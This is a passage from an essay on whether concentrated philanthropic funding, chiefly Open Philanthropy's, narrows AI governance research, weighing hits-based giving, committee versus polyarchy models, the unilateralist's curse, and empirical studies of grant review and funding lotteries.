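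Corporate power is a slightly different case because it overlaps with one of the funder's fears. lukeprog named the concentration of power, alongside loss of control, as one of the risks that might turn out to be the most worrying. Open Philanthropy might therefore be very interested in a scholar who studies whether one AI company could come to dominate a government, but probably not in one who studies how the same company treats its contract workers or bargains with a town over a data center.

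Defenders reasonably reply that no funder owes money to work outside its purpose. If Open Philanthropy had to support every view of what matters about AI, it could hardly have a purpose. Nobody accuses a cancer charity of narrowing medicine because it neglects asthma. Other foundations fund work on present harms, as the donors to the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund did in 2017, and a scholar who thinks Open Philanthropy asks the wrong question can apply to those foundations.

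This reply is enough to clear the funder of unfairness, but it doesn't show that the field is as varied as it should be. A cancer charity that paid for most of a country's medical research would leave asthma patients worse off than several charities would, however properly it behaved. Jason, a participant in the 2024 discussion, thought it generally wrong to criticize donors for declining to fund things that conflict with their values, but he also thought that a donor as important as Good Ventures should be open about what it won't fund. He had right-of-center policy work in mind, but his reasoning is sensible and applies equally well to work on present harms. Someone who cares about a neglected subject might decide to earn money and donate it rather than do the research herself, but only if she knows that the largest donor will never fund that subject.

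## The case for letting one person decide instead of a committee

Robin Hanson received three years of funding from Open Philanthropy even though its staff were not convinced by his scenario. A committee that needed most of its members to believe in the scenario would probably have turned him down. Defenders of concentrated funding argue from cases like his that one well-informed person with authority is more willing than a panel to support research agendas that reject premises most of the field accepts. This is a good argument against panels, but much of the same reasoning favors several independent funders over one.

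### From expected value to a single decider

Holden Karnofsky made the case in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, where he called the approach hits-based giving. He began by comparing two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 premature deaths. Both prevent an expected 500 deaths, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either.

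Karnofsky argued that risky grants will often be the better choice, because a few enormous successes probably account for most of the good that philanthropy does. He was willing to support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail. His examples of successes included the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution, and crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, which by one account Katharine McCormick alone funded. He admitted that people remember successes and forget failures. But he thought these donors had not come from a huge pool, since each would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue.

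A funder needs to make many grants like the risky one above before it can count on a success. The chance that all of them fail is 35 percent with ten grants and about 4 percent with thirty. A large foundation can therefore accept odds that would leave most small donors without a single success, which is a modest argument in favor of large funders.

The argument for having one person choose risky grants assumes that other funders have neglected some good projects. Projects that experts agree on have usually found a funder, so the best remaining ones tend to look odd. Karnofsky thought that when many people with very different perspectives compromise, they usually reach a defensible decision but seldom an extraordinary one. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of ten. The odd one gets 10, 2 and 2, an average of 4.7, and the sensible one gets 6 from everybody. A committee that averages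 the scores would fund the sensible proposal, while the reviewer who gave the 10 would have funded the odd one.

That reviewer may have seen something the others missed, or may be wrong. Karnofsky's answer was to let the person who knew most about each cause largely determine its strategy and grants. He extended the same trust to grantees through the "no strings" principle. Giving one expert that much authority was still an aim in 2016, because every grant also needed approval from Karnofsky and Cari Tuna.

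He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy would sometimes side with a minority of experts, enter controversies, and make grants it could not fully justify in writing. Outsiders would often think its staff overconfident and poorly informed, and he accepted that they might be right. To reduce this risk, staff were to disclose their connections, look for the best counterarguments, and consult colleagues who had no ties to the applicant. Even with these precautions, he expected to recommend some grants that many of his friends strongly supported and hardly anyone else found interesting.

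### What the current version keeps and drops

Coefficient Giving still publishes a version of the essay, with the same $1 million example and a principle headed "We don't require consensus". Staff now add that if committees of seasoned professionals launched every startup, there would be many solid companies and few breakthroughs. Senior leaders must still approve grants, but they often defer to the staff closest to the work, and experienced staff can approve some discretionary grants themselves. One grant went from proposal to approval in three days.

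Other changes make the approach more cautious. Besides asking for clear goals and legible outputs, staff forecast each grant's chance of success and track how the forecasts turn out. They also suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treat this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases. In the $1 million example, if the real chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is 5 percent instead of 10, the risky grant would prevent 250 deaths on average, while the safe one would still prevent 500.

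The shorter version omits the 2016 passages on controversy and intellectual bubbles, as well as Karnofsky's example of the donors who built up the conservative legal movement in the United States. The examples now include the March of Dimes, which paid for Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine. As with the "no strings" principle, the cuts may only reflect the shorter length, but readers now get the case for bold individual judgment without Karnofsky's warning about bubbles.

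Coefficient Giving describes three successful bets in detail: David Baker's protein design laboratory, whose work won a Nobel Prize in 2024; the movement to allow more housing; and campaigns against caging hens. None is about AI governance, where it is much harder to tell whether a bet has succeeded.

### Counting the chances

Karnofsky's claim about consensus is partly a claim about probability, and economists have worked out the mathematics. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of arranging people who evaluate projects, all of whom make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower office approves it and then a higher one does. In a polyarchy, separate organizations can each start projects, so a project that one rejects can still go to another.

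If two evaluators judge independently and each approves a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy, which requires both to approve, accepts it with probability *p*². A polyarchy, which requires only one approval, accepts it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*. The difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that the evaluators disagree. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

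Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size. If at least *k* of *n* members must approve, the chance of acceptance is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*.

Suppose an unusual but useful project has a 30 percent chance of convincing any given evaluator. One person deciding funds it 30 percent of the time. A majority of three funds it 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6 percent of the time, and three people who must all agree fund it only 2.7 percent of the time. If the applicant can apply to three separate funders and needs only one to say yes, the chance of funding is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7 percent.

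On these figures, Karnofsky is right about committees, especially those that require unanimity. But the applicant does more than twice as well with three separate funders as with one. Karnofsky wrote that he would be more optimistic about "a world of individuals pursuing ideas that they're excited about" than one in which people agree beforehand on what to pursue. That world is a polyarchy, and a field with one large funder does not closely resemble it. Sah made a similar point about business in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991) when he called an economy with very few venture capitalists more hierarchical than one with many.

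A majority vote lowers a project's chance of approval only if most evaluators would reject it. If each evaluator has a 70 percent chance of approving a project, a majority of three approves it 78.4 percent of the time, which is more often than one person would. Because committees amplify the typical member's view, they put heterodox work at a disadvantage, but a researcher whose agenda fits the prevailing view has little reason to fear them.

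The model also implies that Open Philanthropy got the benefit of individual judgment only to the extent that its leaders deferred to staff, approving projects they would not have chosen themselves. In a hierarchy of three, a project needs approval from a program officer and then two senior people. If each judged independently and had a 30 percent chance of being convinced, the project's chance of approval would be 2.7 percent, the same as with a unanimous committee of three. If the two senior people instead approved 90 percent of what the officer sent them, it would be 24.3 percent.

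A large funder could imitate a polyarchy by employing several officers in the same area and letting any one of them approve a grant. Three independent officers would then give the unusual project the same 65.7 percent chance as three foundations. Karnofsky instead wanted the best-informed person to be largely in charge of each cause. Under that arrangement, an applicant with an idea about AI governance would gain little from the independence of officers who handle other causes, such as farm animals.

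The figure for separate funders is probably too high because each has reason to be stricter. Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that an evaluator in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check her approvals and that others have already turned down some of the projects she sees. If each of the three funders approved the unusual project 20 percent of the time instead of 30, its overall chance of approval would fall to 48.8 percent, which is still well above its chance with a single funder.

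Over time, the number of funders also affects which projects people propose. Sah observed that if an economy almost always rejects unfamiliar ideas, inventors will stop coming up with them, even valuable ones. Oliver Habryka makes a similar argument about conservative AI policy groups, which people may never have founded because the main donor was reluctant. Sah also gave an example from economics, his own field. Two journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing financial options before one of them accepted it. If there had been only one economics journal, the first rejection could have kept the paper from being published.

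### When the funders think alike

The advantage of having several funders depends on how independently they judge. If each of three funders has a 30 percent chance of approving a project and they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 65.7 percent. If they read the same reports, take the same advice and always reach the same verdict, the chance is 30 percent, the same as with one funder. If they share a single verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is about 48 percent, halfway between the two.

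A committee whose members always agree makes the same decisions as any one of them would alone. If each of three such members would approve an unusual project 30 percent of the time, the committee will too, even under a rule of unanimity, so replacing it with one person gains only speed. Defenders of individual judgment therefore have to assume that people who know the field disagree a good deal about which projects are promising. But that disagreement would also make several funders with different staff better than one. If people who know the field mostly agree, neither committees nor concentration makes much difference to what gets funded, and critics should look for the cause of any narrowness in the community.

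The number of funders is a poor guide to how many chances an applicant has, because twenty donors who follow one adviser amount to roughly one decision-maker. But the funds that let other people distribute some of Moskovitz's money may add an independent decision-maker, which helps a researcher whose idea a program officer didn't understand.

A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a web forum essay, gave an example of false independence. If 90 percent of a population takes its opinion from the same guru, the guru's view will look like a broad consensus, and the remaining 10 percent will look like eccentrics even if they reached their shared conclusion separately. Agreement among people who don't usually agree is better evidence. Karnofsky's safeguards against bubbles were meant to provide some of that evidence inside one organization, but an organization that hires people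 for their connections in a field will struggle to get much.

### The defense's best reply

Defenders of concentrated funding can reply that some unusual projects are harmful, and that a field with many funders will pay for more of those as well as more useful ones.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some action without the others' consent. Each estimates the action's value with some error. If the action is harmful, everyone suffers the consequences when even one person wrongly thinks it good and takes it. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits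 in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose each evaluator has a 10 percent chance of wrongly backing a harmful project. The table compares the four arrangements for one harmful project and one useful project that produces 100 units of benefit if funded. The last three columns give the expected total when the harmful project does 100, 200 or 300 units of damage.

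| Who decides | Chance of funding the useful project | Chance of funding the harmful project | Total if harm is 100 | Total if harm is 200 | Total if harm is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 10% | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 2.8% | 18.8 | 16 | 13.2 |
| All three must agree | 2.7% | 0.1% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Any one of three separate funders | 65.7% | 27.1% | 38.6 | 11.5 | −15.6 |

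Three separate funders do best by a wide margin when the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit. Once the harm is twice the benefit, the majority vote does better, and when it is three times the benefit, the separate funders do more harm than good. The curse is therefore a serious objection to simply adding funders, at least for projects that could go badly wrong.

It is a weaker argument for a single decider, who does not come first in any of the three columns. That result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because two more independent opinions contain some information, and a funder who combines them sensibly can't expect to do worse than one who ignores them, leaving aside the work of getting them. A committee of three has to evaluate every proposal three times. With three separate funders, the useful project goes through an average of 2.2 evaluations before one accepts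 it or all three refuse. At about 20 hours of the applicant's time per evaluation, that is 44 hours, compared with 20 for a single decider.

Defenders have a stronger reply if the single decider is a much better judge than other people, as Karnofsky hoped. Suppose an expert backs the useful project 60 percent of the time and the harmful one 5 percent of the time, and the harm is again 200 units. If she decides alone, the expected total is 50. If she sits on a committee with two of the ordinary evaluators, a majority funds the useful project only 34.2 percent of the time, and the total drops to about 30. If the three run separate funds, the total is about 34, because the others sometimes fund the harmful project after she has refused. On these assumptions, the expected total is highest when she controls all the money.

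The right person is hard to find. Sah assumed that people can judge ability only to a limited degree before they give someone authority. He compared a society to a fortune divided among investment managers. If the managers are picked at random from the same pool, the expected return is the same with one manager as with many, but the results vary much more with one. Sah was writing about governments, and noted that highly centralized ones had produced both South Korea's rapid growth and Idi Amin's rule. A field that depends on one program officer runs a similar risk, and outsiders may need many years to learn how the choice turned out.

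Bostrom and his coauthors considered a rule similar to having a dominant funder. Only the tallest person able to act may decide, and everyone else must accept the decision. This removes the curse, because the group no longer acts on whichever estimate is highest. But it gives no protection against the tallest person's mistakes, and in their simulations a majority vote did better. The largest donor in AI governance presumably has more relevant knowledge than the tallest person in a room. Still, Good Ventures became the main funder because its founders were rich and interested early, which doesn't make them the best judges.

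The curse can also work in reverse. When any one of several people can block an action, a useful project fails if one of them underestimates it. If three evaluators each hold a veto and each have a 30 percent chance of approving a useful project, they will block it 97.3 percent of the time. A dominant funder has something like a veto over projects too large for anyone else to pay for, so it can block useful projects as well as harmful ones.

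*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argued that people who act without general approval have mostly benefited everyone else, and that many pressures already discourage them, including the loss of funding and promotion. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded part of this, writing that it is not clear from history that following their principle would have helped, because progress often came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They suggested that the curse might even have been useful in the past, when scholars deferred too much to authority.

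Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) offered a way to tell when the curse matters. A researcher who uses a computer to find a promising malaria drug should usually send it on for further tests even if it may have side effects, because later stages are designed to catch them. Society is much less protected when there is a small chance of extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, or when the technology is new. Armstrong named future AI as an example of all three.

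Most research on AI governance is more like the malaria drug than the rabbits, because a bad paper about licensing AI companies has to get past other researchers, officials and legislators before it can hurt anybody. It is therefore fairly safe to let many funders back papers that the others dislike. A campaign to persuade a government to act faces fewer checks, and a decision to publish dangerous technical details may face none. One commenter on the forum essay proposed the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." For grants, this would mean many independent funders for research, and much more consultation before anyone pays for advocacy that would be hard to undo.

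### Why a bold funder turns cautious in governance

In Karnofsky's $1 million example, the risky grant either saves many lives or does nothing. Governance grants can also do harm. Luke Muehlhauser described this sign uncertainty in his 2020 account for Open Philanthropy, using an example in which a 20 percent chance of harm cut a grant's expected value from 40 units to 20.

For a grant of $1 million, the risk of harm raises the price of a unit of benefit from $25,000 to $50,000. A funder willing to pay at most $40,000 per unit would make the grant without that risk but refuse it with the risk. Muehlhauser concluded that hits-based giving can tolerate more failures that achieve nothing than failures that do damage. Similarly, if the risky grant in Karnofsky's example also had a 5 percent chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected value would fall from 500 lives saved to 250. At 10 percent,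 it would be zero.

One of Muehlhauser's examples was whether it would be good to speed up AI development in general. Doing so might make politics more cooperative by speeding up economic growth, but it would also leave less time to work out how to manage powerful systems safely. He wrote that the funder had no concrete list of goals it considered worth pursuing, because its expectations about their effects kept changing.

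Such caution is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that a bold funder will tolerate unusual agendas in this field. A medical funder that backs an odd theory of disease despite its doubts mainly risks wasting money. By contrast, an AI governance funder that believes rapid progress is dangerous will see a proposal to study how governments could speed it up as harmful, not just unlikely to work. The more an agenda conflicts with the funder's premises, the more likely the funder is to see it as harmful. So hits-based reasoning often gives funders the least reason to support the projects that would do most to widen the field.

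When one person decides, the estimate of harm also depends on one set of beliefs. Someone who is mistaken about whether faster progress is dangerous will reject a whole family of useful projects, year after year. Independent funders would make different mistakes. A dominant funder also has less chance to learn from others. Karnofsky warned that if Open Philanthropy backed exciting projects that nobody else supported, without understanding them deeply, it might end up with the ones that others had turned down for good reasons. That warning is most useful when there are other serious funders whose refusals are informative.

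### Foundations as a means of discovery

The political philosopher Rob Reich has defended foundations on broader grounds. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, he called them a way of promoting plutocratic voices, with little accountability and generous tax subsidies, and asked what could make them legitimate in a democracy. He had given two answers in a 2013 essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). The pluralism argument is that foundations reduce government orthodoxy by decentralizing decisions about which public goods to provide. The discovery argument is that they can take risks on social policy over a longer period than companies or elected officials can.

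The discovery argument fits Good Ventures' early grants for AI governance well, since governments and companies had little reason to pay for such long-range work and Good Ventures could wait. The argument holds even with only one foundation, so a defender can fairly use it to explain why a single donor could legitimately start the field.

The pluralism argument is much harder to apply to one dominant foundation. If a single donor pays for most of the independent research on a subject, decisions about it are hardly decentralized, although the donor may still be a useful counterweight to government. A contributor to Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* valued foundations as a protected outlet for minority perspectives. People who worried about transformative AI were such a minority in 2016, and Good Ventures gave them that outlet. Researchers who reject that focus are now a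 minority among those its money supports, and they need a different foundation to give them one.

Discovery also works better with many foundations, for the reasons in Sah and Stiglitz's model. One foundation can run many experiments, but its staff choose all of them, so an idea that no one on the staff finds promising never gets tried. The discovery argument therefore justifies having a foundation in the field and is a further reason to want several.

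Reich also thought that a foundation has to be willing to look bad. In *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, his reply to critics in Boston Review, he disagreed with Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, who felt accountable to public opinion. Reich objected that a foundation that worries about its reputation will take fewer risks, which undermines the discovery argument. Karnofsky had said something similar when he accepted that Open Philanthropy would often appear overconfident. If Habryka is right that Open Philanthropy later preferred grantees who posed no risk to its reputation, it gave up part of what Reich thought could justify a foundation's power.

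A foundation that is free to take risks may also choose not to take them. The education historian Diane Ravitch, who took part in the same debate, wrote in *Funding Conventional Wisdom* (2013) that foundations had spent decades trying diverse ways to improve schools, and that twenty years earlier she would have agreed with Reich about their unique capacity to take chances. She wrote that this had changed about a dozen years before, when Ford, Carnegie, Rockefeller and a few other traditional funders of new ideas in education receded. Foundations still did not answer to voters or shareholders, but the ones that had used that freedom to experiment no longer led the field.

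## What studies of science funding found about panels and individual judgment

Karnofsky's argument for giving one well-informed person authority implies that panels reject unusual proposals too often, and that a person free to overrule a panel would fund more of them without getting worse results. Researchers have tested these predictions mostly in medicine and energy research. Their studies suggest that reviewers mark down very novel work, although they do so before any committee meets. The studies also suggest that individual discretion leads to bolder choices, but it is much less clear whether those choices are better.

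### How reviewers score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in an American medical school's grant competition. They randomly assigned about 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers from the school, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers worked alone and did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reading it.

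The researchers measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. A librarian assigned each proposal standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. A proposal with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 11 were new, a sixth of its pairs would count as novel.

The more novel proposals got lower scores. After adjustments for topic, the applicant's record and the proposal's length and layout, the gap between the least and the most novel was about 2.7 points. Scores rose at first as novelty increased, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, so reviewers seem to have liked novelty only in small amounts. The penalty looks smaller in an earlier analysis by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012), *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*. One standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's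 ranking by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150, which matters mostly to proposals near the cutoff. Doubts about the feasibility of novel projects could explain only a minority of the penalty.

This result is less secure than the design suggests, because the researchers assigned reviewers at random but could not randomize how novel the proposals were. They had the data needed for their adjustments only for proposals from inside the university, so the adjusted analysis used only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without the adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues think the adjustments reveal a real bias that other differences between proposals had hidden, but they concede that very novel projects might be worse on average.

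These reviewers never met, so the bias, if it is real, is not an effect of committees. A bias they share would remain whether their scores were averaged or one of them decided alone. Karnofsky's argument works only if the single decider is less biased against novelty than the typical expert, and the experiment doesn't show how to find such a person.

Another result is more reliable because it rests on random assignment. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, probably because experts notice more flaws. The gap between the nearest and most distant reviewers was about one point. Boudreau and colleagues also found signs that experts distinguish better among the strongest proposals, which supports Karnofsky's wish to put the best-informed person in charge. But that person may judge rival approaches in her own specialty especially harshly and be more lenient toward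 work from a distant discipline.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores, and differences in how generous the reviewers were explained 19 percent. When the researchers ranked the proposals again using only the score from the reviewer with the closest expertise, the average proposal moved about 32 places. An applicant's chances therefore depend heavily on who reads the proposal. Such disagreement gives separate funders their advantage in Sah and Stiglitz's calculation, since a proposal that one reader dislikes may well appeal to the next.

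### When reviewers see each other's scores

Committees could still add bias when their members share opinions. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded*, tested this in two competitions at a large American medical school, with 369 reviewers, 97 proposals and 761 reviews. Reviewers first scored each proposal alone. Most then saw a range of scores, supposedly from other reviewers, and could change their own. The researchers had invented those scores so that they would vary independently of the proposal's quality.

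Reviewers changed their scores more after seeing lower scores from others than after seeing higher ones. Compared with reviewers who saw scores close to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. In the second competition, reviewers also had to explain their decisions. Among those who saw lower scores, 85 percent of comments dealt with the proposal's merits, often citing weaknesses the reviewers had missed, compared with 74 percent among those who saw higher scores. Reviewers who saw higher scores were more likely to say that they trusted their first judgment.

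This could hurt proposals that divide opinion. Suppose one proposal gets a 9 and a 3 and another gets two 6s, so both average 6. If the first proposal's reviewers compare scores and adjust them by the average amounts, the 9 becomes 8.24 and the 3 becomes 3.45, and the average falls to about 5.8. The second proposal's reviewers have no reason to change their scores, so their proposal now ranks higher.

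To estimate the practical effect, Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews for which the invented scores matched what the other reviewers really thought. Reviewers lowered 40 of these scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. On the revised scores, four of the ten winners in the first competition and two of the five in the second would have lost their places.

Among reviewers who had given middling scores, the asymmetry is in the same direction as in the full sample, but weaker. This comparison is fairer because these reviewers could have seen either higher or lower scores, whereas a reviewer who had given a very high score could hardly have seen a higher one. The difference between their average cut and average rise was small, at 0.63 points against 0.56, or 0.66 against 0.50 after adjusting for the original score.

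The researchers also did not measure how risky or novel the proposals were, or track their outcomes. They called a project conservative if it had few weaknesses, so their conclusion that sharing favors conservative projects assumes that bold ones have more visible flaws. Sharing also reduced disagreement among reviewers, and some who lowered their scores may have been correcting real mistakes.

If the effect is real, replacing the committee with one person doesn't remove it, because the experiment measured how individuals changed their own minds. Karnofsky told his staff to consult colleagues and look for the best counterarguments, and an officer who reacts as these reviewers did will give more weight to a colleague's doubts than to equally strong praise. An officer or a panel can take a precaution with little effort by recording everyone's judgment before anybody sees anyone else's.

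Panels could also change how they combine scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that public agencies typically base decisions on a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A panel could keep its reviewers and set aside a tenth of its budget for proposals that got top marks from at least one of them. That would provide much of what Karnofsky wanted from a single decision-maker, but a different reviewer could be the one who decides each time.

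### Do panels know anything?

Giving up panels would be a mistake if their scores help predict which projects will succeed. Danielle Li and Leila Agha, cited in Goldstein and Kearney's *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024), found that review scores at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) explained some of the variation in what grants later produced. They studied 137,215 grants the NIH funded from 1980 through 2008. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better, and generally funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

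Some applicants would have done well anyway because of their record or university. Among applicants with similar backgrounds in the same field and year, a score about ten points worse was associated with 7 percent fewer publications and 15 percent fewer citations. The relationship was stronger for the most cited papers, with 19 percent fewer in the top 1 percent and about 22 percent fewer in the top 0.1 percent. This is evidence against the view that panels can recognize only safe, ordinary work.

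However, the numbers cover only grants that the NIH funded. They show that reviewers could rank the proposals they liked, but not what the rejected ones would have achieved. A panel could rank its favorites correctly and still reject every unusual idea. Citations are also an imperfect test because they come from the same scientific community as the reviewers, so a panel may predict what its colleagues will cite without knowing how important that work will prove.

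Later researchers found the scores less predictive. According to Goldstein and Kearney, Fang and co-authors used the same data and concluded that scores predicted performance only for grants in the top percentiles. Lauer and co-workers studied one NIH institute and found no link between score and productivity after accounting for grant size. These findings suggest that panels can identify some excellent proposals but can do little to separate the good ones, which are the proposals a funder with a limited budget has to choose among.

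NIH staff can depart from reviewers' recommendations when choosing who receives Kirschstein awards, which support scientists in training. The recommendations predicted good science and independent research careers better than the staff's discretion did. Staff may have had other aims, such as a balance among fields, but the example shows that permission to overrule a panel doesn't by itself produce better choices.

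### Program directors who can overrule reviewers

The strongest evidence for discretion comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US Department of Energy agency that copied many of its practices from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. ARPA-E hires technical experts as program directors for three-year terms. A director designs a program with specific targets and invites proposals. Outside experts score and comment on each proposal, and applicants can reply. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) said that the agency's culture of openness and empowerment encouraged risk taking, and that the agency did not strictly follow the reviewers' ranking.

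ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but doesn't have to follow them, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare what the directors chose with what the reviewers would have chosen. They used proposals from 2009 to 2015 and interviewed several directors. The directors had chosen about half the funded projects despite low scores. They were more likely to choose a proposal when its reviewers disagreed, particularly if at least one reviewer championed it, and seemed to prefer proposals that reviewers called "creative". On average, the low-scoring projects did as well as the others on short-term measures.

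Directors therefore used their freedom much as Karnofsky would have hoped. A funder that ranked projects only by average score would have passed over many of these. The low-scoring projects performed about as well as the others, so the directors' extra boldness did not obviously worsen results.

This does not show that the directors chose better than the reviewers would have. Suppose a director who can fund ten projects takes five of the reviewers' top ten and replaces the other five with lower-ranked projects. Goldstein and Kearney in effect compare her five additions with the five top-ranked projects she kept. A test of her judgment would compare the additions with the five she dropped, but a project without a grant may never happen, so it is usually unknown whether the dropped projects could have been much better or much worse than her additions.

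The measures also cover only the early years, but ARPA-E was set up to change how the country produces and uses energy, which takes decades. The study is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. It grew out of consulting for the National Academies' assessment, so the two are not independent. The paper also discloses that Kearney invests for a firm that supports some companies that have ARPA-E funding.

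ARPA-E's directors had scores and comments from a panel of several experts, and they often sided with a reviewer whom the others had outvoted. Their record supports letting one person read a panel's opinions and ignore the average score, but it is much weaker support for letting an officer rely on her own contacts and ask for outside reviews only when she wants them.

ARPA-E's directors took risks on methods, but applicants had to accept the goal a director had set. In 2010, one director invited proposals for electric-car batteries that would cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the usual price was $800 to $1,200. ARPA-E allocated $35 million and funded ten teams. The director could back a chemistry that most reviewers thought hopeless, but a researcher who thought the country should build railways instead had nothing to apply for. This limit matters for the narrowing charge because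 researchers with heterodox agendas in AI governance usually disagree with the goal itself.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) recommend this model only for mission-oriented research on early-stage technologies. AI governance is at an early stage and has a mission in a loose sense, but it has no measure like price per kilowatt-hour that would show program officers when they had backed a bad idea. They therefore have less chance to improve their judgment, and their superiors have less reason to trust it.

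### Longer and freer grants

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied what happens after scientists are selected for funding. They compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that gives selected scientists long and flexible support, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The NIH scientists had short review cycles, had to define their deliverables in advance, and risked losing their funding if a project failed.

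Hughes investigators were outstanding before the institute chose them, so a plain comparison would overstate the program's effect. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose records made them look like probable Hughes appointees, and they compared changes over time instead of levels. Hypothetically, if Hughes investigators went from two important papers to five after their appointment while the comparison group went from two to three, the program's estimated effect would be two papers, not three.

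In this comparison, Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggested the program had led them to explore new lines of inquiry. The institute may have spotted promise that did not show up in publication records, which weighting cannot correct for. Its support also combined money, time, prestige and tolerance of failure, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

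The result supports the freedom defense more than the case for a single decider. If it carries over to AI governance, a scholar with five years of general support should explore more than one who has to promise four reports by next summer. But a funder that chooses its grantees by committee can offer that support too, so the study is a reason to give longer and looser grants, whoever chooses the grantees.

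### Choosing by lottery

Reviewers and program directors both fund work they can recognize as promising. The philosopher of science Shahar Avin has studied what a field loses by relying on their judgment, and whether a funder would do better to choose partly at random.

*Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (Avin 2017) describes a computer simulation based on an earlier model by the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon. Their model represents a research topic as a landscape in which each point is one approach to the topic, similar approaches lie close together, and the height of a point is the importance of what a researcher would find there. Simulated researchers work at their own points and tend to move uphill, but they can see only nearby points.

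Avin added a central funder that decides who gets to work, and let the landscape change as research goes on. For example, once somebody completes a project, others gain little by repeating it. One version of the funder imitates peer review by choosing the best of the projects the community already knows enough to judge. Another chooses at random from all the candidates.

Avin found that on large landscapes, funding with an explicit random element did significantly better than peer review at producing important findings. Reviewers on a small landscape soon know most of it and can choose well, but on a large one they keep funding the areas they know and miss more important ones.

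Suppose a topic has 100 possible approaches, and reviewers can judge only the 20 closest to existing work. Four of the other 80 would be extremely valuable, and most of the rest would be useless. A panel that funds only what it can judge will make ten respectable grants and fund none of the four. A lottery that funds ten approaches at random has a 35 percent chance of funding at least one of them, and a 77 percent chance after three rounds without repeats. But on average, about eight of its ten first-round grants go to approaches reviewers cannot judge, and most of those achieve nothing. The lottery is worthwhile only if the four approaches are valuable enough to justify the failed grants.

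*Funding Science by Lottery* adds that a project's value changes as other people make discoveries, and uses the search for the structure of DNA as its example. Reviewers judge projects by what was valuable before, which favors familiar work. Some randomness in funding decisions can offset this bias.

This is an argument against trusting anyone's judgment too far, whether a panel's or a brilliant program officer's. The officer may see further than the panel, but she still can't see most of a large enough landscape. AI governance looks like a large landscape because it is young, it draws on many disciplines, and nobody knows which technology it will have to govern. If the model fits, a dominant funder should worry more about what its staff can't see than about whether one or three of them make the decision.

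Projects in the model can be worthless but can't do damage, so its advice suits research better than advocacy.

*Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin 2018) describes three programs that aim to encourage novel ideas and select grants partly by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand started its Explorer Grants in 2013. The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" program and the Seed Projects of New Zealand's Science for Technological Innovation challenge both added a lottery in 2017.

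In a typical partial lottery, reviewers remove the proposals that fail a basic standard and then draw the winners at random from the rest. Suppose a program has 100 applicants and ten grants, and 40 proposals pass the standard. Each of the 40 then has a 25 percent chance of a grant. If reviewers had ranked the proposals instead, their favorite would have been certain of a grant, and an odd proposal ranked 35th would have had no chance.

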